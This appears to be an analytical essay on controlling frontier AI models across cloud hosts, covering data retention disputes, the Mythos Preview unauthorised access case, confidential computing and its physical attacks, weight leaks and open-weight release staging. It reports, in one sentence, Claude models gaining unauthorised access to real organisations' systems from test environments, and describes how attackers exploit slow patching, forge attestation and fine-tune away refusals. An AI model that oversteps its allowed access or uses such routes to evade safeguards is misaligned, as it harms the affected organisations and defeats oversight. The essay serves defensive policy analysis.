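In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026), OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its permissive cyber models where it had no visibility into their use, such as under zero data retention. It said this applied particularly to third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, their environment and their purpose. The warning makes sense because, when a model rarely refuses requests, preventing misuse depends mostly on monitoring.

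### Why customers want the developer kept out

Many businesses choose a cloud platform so that the model's developer will not see their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that prompts to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed within AWS, and that this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass customers' legal and security reviews. But to use Fable 5 when it launched in June, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them.

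The terms quickly drew objections. A German practitioner called them a deal breaker, and a healthcare customer pointed out that it could not legally share patient data without a special contract, which it had with AWS but not with Anthropic. The security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock had been valuable as a neutral place between companies and model developers, and that American legal requests could reach Anthropic's records. AWS is also an American company, so moving the records there addresses only part of this concern, and keeping no records would address more of it.

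PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft also objected to the retention terms, and that Anthropic could keep prompts for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them as violating its usage policy.

For a bank, the developer is an outside party that should get only the access it needs. If the developer keeps its own copy of the bank's prompts, a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. To try to limit this risk, Anthropic prevents its staff from reading retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process that records each access in a tamper-proof log. These controls should reassure a customer worried about curious employees, but they don't help a customer whose rules forbid sending the data to the developer.

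Rules about where data may go can exclude a platform even when the developer's security is good. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, so customers could not keep processing within Europe. A practitioner on Reddit said a big Dutch bank had banned using Claude through Foundry for this reason. The claim is anonymous, but it describes an ordinary compliance decision.

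By late July, Anthropic's policy was to leave retained data with AWS or Google when customers used those companies' services. By October, AWS treated the setting for sharing prompts with developers as obsolete. Customers regained one of the protections they wanted, but Anthropic gave up its direct view of their traffic.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a compromise that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers. The monitoring records can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

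This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch them. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the suspect. Anthropic makes such misuse less likely by limiting the scheme to eligible organisations, but it again relies on having chosen its customers well.

The scheme was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. On Bedrock, this exception lasts until 31 December 2026. Classifiers can still block individual requests, but nobody keeps the records that Anthropic said in June it needed to detect the more complicated attacks. The risk may be small if these customers are mostly banks and other closely supervised companies. But this is still a large exception to a safety requirement, and Anthropic made it because those companies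 would otherwise have found the model difficult to use.

### Fixes that arrive at different times

OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o on its own service. A developer whose model runs on several clouds may have to wait for each host to change the version it serves.

Hosts already keep different schedules for retiring models. Anthropic tells customers that partners set the retirement dates on platforms they operate, and that these dates can differ from its own. Google Cloud will not retire Fable 5 before 8 June 2027. Bedrock will keep Fable 5.1 until at least 1 September 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Long notice gives customers time to rewrite their software, but it also gives attackers longer to use an old version if its safeguards are weaker than those of the new one.

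Foundry customers can use every Claude model available on the platform if Anthropic hosts it, but only some if Microsoft does. A customer that needs its data processed on Microsoft's computers may have to stay on an older model, even if Anthropic has corrected a fault in a newer one.

The delay matters more for attacks than for ordinary faults. Suppose a developer corrects a problem on its own service after six hours, and a host that carries 40% of the traffic installs the same fix after 72 hours. Weighted by traffic, the average exposure is:

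(0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 72) = 32.4 hours

That is a fair measure for a fault that affects users at random. But an attacker with an account on each service can use a jailbreak for the full 72 hours by switching to the service that is still vulnerable.

The developer could require hosts to install emergency updates within a few hours. It could also run one classifier on its own servers and require every host to use it. Changes to the classifier would then take effect on all hosts at once, but customers' prompts would go to the developer, which many customers chose a cloud platform to avoid. On Foundry, Anthropic can make most changes itself because it operates the model, though it still has two sets of infrastructure to update.

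Separate hosts also make a canary stage less informative. Strictly speaking, Fable 5 on Bedrock is a different version from Fable 5 on Anthropic's service, so a canary stage on one could miss a fault caused by the other's software. Each host would need its own small trial, and each trial would be less likely to reveal a rare fault because it would handle fewer requests.

### Revocation through an intermediary

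The June directive also tested whether a developer can withdraw a model through a host. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records a notice at 9:26 pm, just over four hours later, in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions. Access may have ended before or after the notice.

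This was an easy case because AWS had to remove two whole models and was acting on a government order. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was available again on Bedrock on 1 July, only a day after the government lifted the controls.

Removing one bad user is harder. When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account's contact address to ask how the customer is using Bedrock, and it can suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. This gives an honest security team a chance to explain that it was testing its own systems, but it may also give a thief more time. If Anthropic identifies a suspicious customer from evidence elsewhere, it has to persuade AWS to act.

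If AWS closes the legal software company's account because of one stolen login, all 10,000 lawyers lose the service. If AWS instead asks the company to remove the thief, the company needs logs detailed enough to identify the thief and someone on duty to read the request when it arrives.

Customers may need to withdraw permissions they have granted. After AWS removed Fable 5 in June, some accounts were still set to allow data sharing. InfoQ advised customers to restore zero retention with an organisation-wide rule. It also warned that a newer part of Bedrock wrote to a different log, so security software that monitored only the usual log would have missed the change.

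### The Mythos Preview case

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group communicated through a private Discord channel and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. An employee of an Anthropic contractor reportedly helped, at least in part by misusing the contractor's access.

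Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Bloomberg's reporting is the source for the launch-day timing, the contractor's role and the claim that the group meant no harm. The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model. The group's intentions are much harder to verify, and an outsider cannot rule out that a member used the model for something harmful.

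Anthropic later said that contractors misused their access in April, which fits the same events. The two weeks of exposure match the time between the launch and Bloomberg's report, which supports the claim that contractors were responsible. Those two weeks were more than a fifth of the 63 days defenders had before Fable 5's public release.

Two days after Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated the claim. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of a warning from an outsider. If that outsider was Bloomberg or someone who had heard from Bloomberg, the claim was probably out of date by the time it was repeated. Otherwise, Anthropic may have closed one route while another remained open. The public accounts do not establish which of these happened.

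David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, so a leak "was bound to happen." He is probably right, since even a small yearly risk per person adds up across thousands, as it does for employees who can read the weights. His other conclusion, that China must already have obtained the model, doesn't follow. A contractor's help might not have been available to anyone else, though a state would certainly have had a motive to look for it.

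### RUSI's framework applied to the case

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for outside evaluators of closed models, but most of it also fits contractors. The framework draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts. It defines three levels of access: AL1 (queries only), AL2 (part of the internals, and possibly fine-tuning) and AL3 (the full weights and training data).

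The researchers rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Reading the model's internals is rated high for model theft, and changing them is rated high for sabotage of the model. Permission to send queries has one of the lowest ratings overall, and is rated only medium for stolen credentials and for access that continues after the agreed period.

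The Mythos case exposes a weakness in these ratings. The group seems to have had only AL1 access, but Anthropic had restricted the model because of what anyone could do by querying it. Permission to query Mythos Preview may well be more dangerous than access to the full weights of a weak model. A useful rating must reflect the model's abilities as well as the depth of access. Hurel and colleagues do call their ratings indicative and warn that access that seems low-risk can still lead to serious exploitation.

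They also assign each recommended control to the developer or to both parties jointly. The last column below is an inference about the Mythos case.

| Recommended control | Responsible | Likely effect in the Mythos case |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Developer | Prevents it, if the contractor's work did not require the model |
| Multifactor login and hardware keys | Developer | Little effect on a contractor with valid access |
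| Credentials that expire automatically | Developer | Shortens it, unless the contractor can renew them |
| Monitoring for unusual use | Both | Shortens it, if someone notices |
| Security assessment before access begins | Both | May reveal the weakness in advance |
| Removal of access when work ends | Both | No effect while the contractor is still employed |
| Duty to report a breach | Both | No effect until the vendor knows about it |

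Least privilege would probably have helped most. A contractor's account should reach only the models on an explicit list, and a newly announced model should be on nobody's list until someone adds it. This would hardly hinder routine work such as labelling data. Monitoring would have been the next defence, but it failed. Shared responsibility may make such failures more likely, because the developer and the vendor can each assume that the other is doing the monitoring.

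Contracts would have done less, because the people on Discord had not signed any. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses on confidentiality, destruction of data and the end of access, which would still give a vendor good reasons to supervise its employees.

Evaluators are harder to restrict than contractors because they need to look for things nobody expected. Letting them query only one finished version reduces the risk of a leak but may also prevent them from finding a hidden fault. Hurel and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work with the weights in secure environments that block export. This is more promising than refusing deeper access, provided the evaluators can run their own tools there.

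An evaluation environment also has to contain the model. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments. A week later, OpenAI promised to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. Recommendations can help a competent partner, but before the test begins, the developer still needs to check that the partner has followed them.

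## When the weights sit on hardware the developer does not control

A developer can check a partner's security before a test begins, but it cannot guard the partner's computers. Anyone who administers a machine or can physically open it can try to read anything it processes. Encrypting the weights on disk does not solve this. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights, prompts and answers normally sit unencrypted in the host's memory while the model runs.

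How much control the developer keeps depends on where the weights are. The table starts with the arrangement that leaves the developer the most control. The entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Where the weights are | Who could copy them | Can the developer roll back a version? | Can the developer revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted at a cloud host | Someone who defeats the hardware protection or finds a flaw in the serving software | Yes, by refusing keys to the faulty version | Yes, by refusing further keys |
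| On a customer's own servers | The customer's administrators, unless hardware protection stops them | Through keys, or with the customer's help | Through keys, or with the customer's help |
| With selected testers | Every tester, and anyone who breaks into a tester's computer | Only by asking | Only by asking |
| Published for download | Anyone | No | No |

### Releasing the key only to approved software

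Confidential computing lets a developer place weights on someone else's computer while keeping control of the key that decrypts them. Suppose the developer sends an encrypted copy of its weights to a cloud host. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The host starts a protected virtual machine, which is a sealed-off part of a server. The processor encrypts that part's memory with keys that the host's own software never receives.
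2. The processor measures the software loaded into the protected machine by computing a short code from it. Changing a single line of the software produces a different code.
3. The processor signs this measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, signs a similar report on its own firmware and settings. Producing and checking these signed reports is called attestation.
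4. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected machine can read. The machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

If one of the host's technicians changed the serving program to save the weights to disk, the measurement would change and the key server would not send the key. The technician could still copy the encrypted file but could not use it.

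The developer can include its classifiers in the approved software, so the host can't remove them without losing the key. It can also prevent a faulty version from starting again by taking that version's measurement off the list. Machines that already have the key would keep running, so the developer can write the software to request permission every hour and erase the weights if none arrives. Revocation would then take effect within an hour, but a long key server outage would shut down every host.

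The same method could ease the dispute over prompts on Amazon Bedrock. A bank could check the measurement for itself to confirm that the approved software does not store its prompts or send them to the developer. The developer would then see no more misuse by the bank than it does under zero data retention, unless both agreed to let the software pass on warnings.

### What the guarantee rests on

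If the hardware works as intended, the host can't read the protected memory or alter it unnoticed, and the developer knows which software was loaded. This protects the weights from the host's administrators, its other customers, and anyone who has broken into its systems. It doesn't protect against jailbreaks or distillation, because those attacks use the model's ordinary answers.

The developer still has to trust the chip maker, since anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. The developer also has to trust the firmware, the software built into the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

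The key server is another target. An attacker who could add a program to the approved list would receive the key without access to the host. Attestation also doesn't show that the approved serving code is free of flaws. The processor will certify the approved program even if it has a bug that lets a customer read the server's memory.

Some information can leak even when the encryption holds. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a research tool that lets a host trace a protected machine's pattern of memory use on Intel processors. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside the guarantees of its own protection, and it advises programmers to write software whose memory use does not depend on secrets.

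Designs built on these chips depend on the same assumptions. PAL*M (2026), a system for proving properties of a model to outsiders, assumes that an attacker controls the host machine but that the GPU hardware is trustworthy, and it excludes physical attacks.

### What it costs in speed

Encrypting the traffic between chips takes time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

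| Test | GPU and work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, model with 7 billion parameters | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, model with 7 billion parameters | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, model with 30 billion parameters | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well-configured software | 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, software as supplied | 30% to 40% |
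| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10% to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger gaps, of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed in confidential mode, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Confidential mode would also have made users wait 22% to 28% longer for the first piece of an answer.

The range is wide because, as Asad and Grunseid found, the delay comes from communication, while the GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before. In one synthetic test, the main processor sent the GPU about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, and confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. With the instructions bundled together, each step took only 4% longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the H200, another Nvidia GPU, the loss shrinks as inputs get longer and the GPU handles more requests at once. A busy service should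 therefore slow down less than a quiet one.

A service that needs 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss, and about 212 more to make up for a 17.5% loss. Adding 31 GPUs is a modest cost for protecting a valuable model, but a host might leave the protection off to avoid adding 212. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in a low figure, though they say Nvidia found similar results. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

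Older GPUs have more serious limitations. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and its direct links to other GPUs are unprotected, so when a model spans several GPUs, data passing between them has to go through the main processor. The next generation, which includes the B200, addresses both problems. This matters for the largest models because they need several GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need at least six B200s, and the server that Asad and Grunseid tested has eight. However, the largest model they ran had 397 billion parameters, and they did not measure models spread over several servers, where encryption is harder to add.

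### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Since 2025, researchers have shown that a person with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, say they needed less than $1,000 for their attack, TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) describes a related attack, Battering RAM, which uses a $50 device and affects servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

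| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory | Can expose the keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Physical access to an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 memory, and a $50 device | Defeats the protection of memory, and on Intel machines can read and change its contents |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, control of its operating system, and under $1,000 | Extracts attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from protected AMD machines |
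| Firmware attack, announced August 2026 | Physical access to an AMD server | Could run the attacker's code on the chip's security processor |

TEE.fail is the most worrying of these for a developer because its effects can spread beyond the machine the attacker opened. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false report that an ordinary computer is protected. Chuang and colleagues ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. A key server that accepted such a report would send the decryption key to the attacker.

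The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* give the same reason for planning no mitigation. The second responds to a report whose contributors included researchers behind Battering RAM. Intel offered partial help against Battering RAM through an extra integrity check on newer processors, and told customers to check how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also calls the firmware attack outside the threat model, but lists patches that the company had begun releasing in November 2025.

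The firmware attack was easier to patch because firmware is software. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness behind Battering RAM, and Intel has indicated the same about TEE.fail. The encryption is part of the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a real fix requires changing that hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that the weakness arose because Intel accepted weaker encryption for servers in order to protect up to a terabyte of memory. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, which is too little for a large model.

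A few months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) called for chip makers to include physical access in their threat models. The chip makers' refusal to do so is defensible for a large cloud company, which has guards, cameras and staff who can't easily open a server unobserved. It is a bigger problem when the chip's purpose is to protect a model from the person who owns the building where it runs.

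Attestation does not show which of these situations applies. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, Nvidia's system proves a GPU's identity and settings but not the machine's location. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. Either measure should stop a thief who forges a report with a key from some other processor, but neither would stop the owner of an approved machine from attacking it.

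Confidential computing is therefore much stronger at a reputable cloud host than on a customer's own servers. The customer has physical access and controls the operating system, and $1,000 is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. Hardware protection would still stop a hacker who reached the customer's network from abroad, and it would force a dishonest employee to do something more conspicuous than copying a file. But if the customer itself is determined to take the weights, the developer has to rely mainly on its contract and on having chosen the customer well.

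### Two leaks from early users

Testers who receive unencrypted weights can copy them without attacking any hardware. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing them over BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down. Within another week or so, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

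Meta had intended to decide case by case who could use LLaMA. After the weights leaked, its application form kept out only people who were unwilling to use an unofficial copy. The leak required only one recipient to share the files or lose control of them. It did not require any failure in the model, and Meta may have judged nearly every applicant correctly.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak after sharing weights with a much smaller group. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's products. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral lost less than it might have because the model was an older one in compressed form. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit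 Mistral, which was realistic because thousands of people could already have saved the file.

Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build such a mark into weights: training the model to respond in a distinctive way to certain inputs, or adding a faint pattern to its parameters. If each tester's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked, which gives testers a good reason to be careful. However, two testers could compare their files to find where they differ, and it is hard to make a mark that is difficult both to notice and to remove. Even a perfect watermark does not help the developer recover leaked weights.

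A developer can avoid most of this risk by hosting the model for testers who only need to send requests. Testers who need the weights could use them inside an environment that blocks export, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for evaluators.

### Why staging ends at publication

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show what changes when a developer publishes weights. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. At that rate, if OpenAI found a serious fault a week after release, people would already have downloaded it about 700,000 times, though many downloads would be repeats.

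The developer cannot roll back a downloaded copy or revoke access to it, because a person who runs the model on her own computer uses neither the developer's router nor an account. Publishing a corrected version does not remove the old one. Honest users may switch if they hear about it, so a new version is a partial remedy for ordinary faults, but someone who wants the old version because it is dangerous will keep it.

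The developer can't add safeguards afterwards either, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing, just as a thief could. Casper and colleagues found that the best existing defences withstand only several hundred steps of such training when other researchers test them. Withstanding thousands of steps would be an impressive research result, but running that many might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

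Legal terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

All the useful stages therefore have to come before publication. A developer can first offer the same weights through an API, where it can watch how people use them and still withdraw the model. Several months of ordinary traffic would reveal many rare faults that offline tests had missed. The developer can then let customers fine-tune the hosted model. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer should not filter customers' training data at this stage, because it wants to see what people would do with the published model. This is sensible as long as the developer keeps the fine-tuned models on its own servers and can shut down dangerous ones.

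Hosted stages will still miss the most careful attackers, who have little reason to reveal a plan on a monitored service if they know the weights will be public in three months. The developer therefore has to imitate them by fine-tuning the model for harm and measuring the result, because testing only the safety-trained version shows little about the versions other people will make from it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported running this kind of test before release.

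If these tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can retrain the model without the material that teaches it. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering material on biological hazards out of the training data took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Filtering resists tampering better than refusals do, because a user has to teach the model something it never learned. But filtering has not always worked, and a model without the knowledge could still answer questions when someone gave it a textbook. Filtering may help even less with hacking, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

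Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and offer intermediate levels of access to other models. They acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This weakens the case for any single developer to hold back, though a delay still gives defenders time to fix their software.

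### Steps between hosting and publishing

Several proposals would let people run a model on their own hardware without giving them a complete, usable copy. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer could revoke access by switching off its part.

Researchers have built systems that split a model between a server and a user's device, mostly to run large models on small devices or to hide users' data from the server. They have done much less to test whether splitting keeps the developer's part secret. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model and the share that is hidden. Splitting also slows the model down, because the two parts have to communicate for every token. If each exchange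 takes 50 milliseconds, communication adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. The developer can hide a larger share of the model to make reconstruction harder, but then the user gains less from running the rest.

Hardware locking would tie a model to approved chips, so that a copied file would not run anywhere else. Other kinds of software already use such locks, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether they could work for open-weight models, and expect them to be useful only in niche applications. Users would need special hardware, which many researchers and small companies lack. TEE.fail also suggests how such a lock might fail, since an attacker who owns the chip can work on it in private. If one owner extracts the weights and shares them, everyone else can run the model without an approved chip.

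Homomorphic encryption, an alternative that does not require trusting the chip, allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish encrypted weights but keep the ability to prepare inputs for them, so users would still need its permission for every request. Chrapek and colleagues say these methods can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, which is fewer than the smallest GPT-2 model had in 2019.

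Verified downloads are the easiest of these steps to introduce, because the developer only has to check each person's identity before sharing the file. LLaMA's release worked roughly this way, and the weights leaked after about a week. Better checks and individual watermarks might have made the leak less likely, but the check applies only to the first person who receives a copy. "Verified" can also mean that the developer signs the file so users can confirm nobody has altered it. Signing protects honest users from a copy with a hidden change, but does not limit what anyone does with the genuine one.
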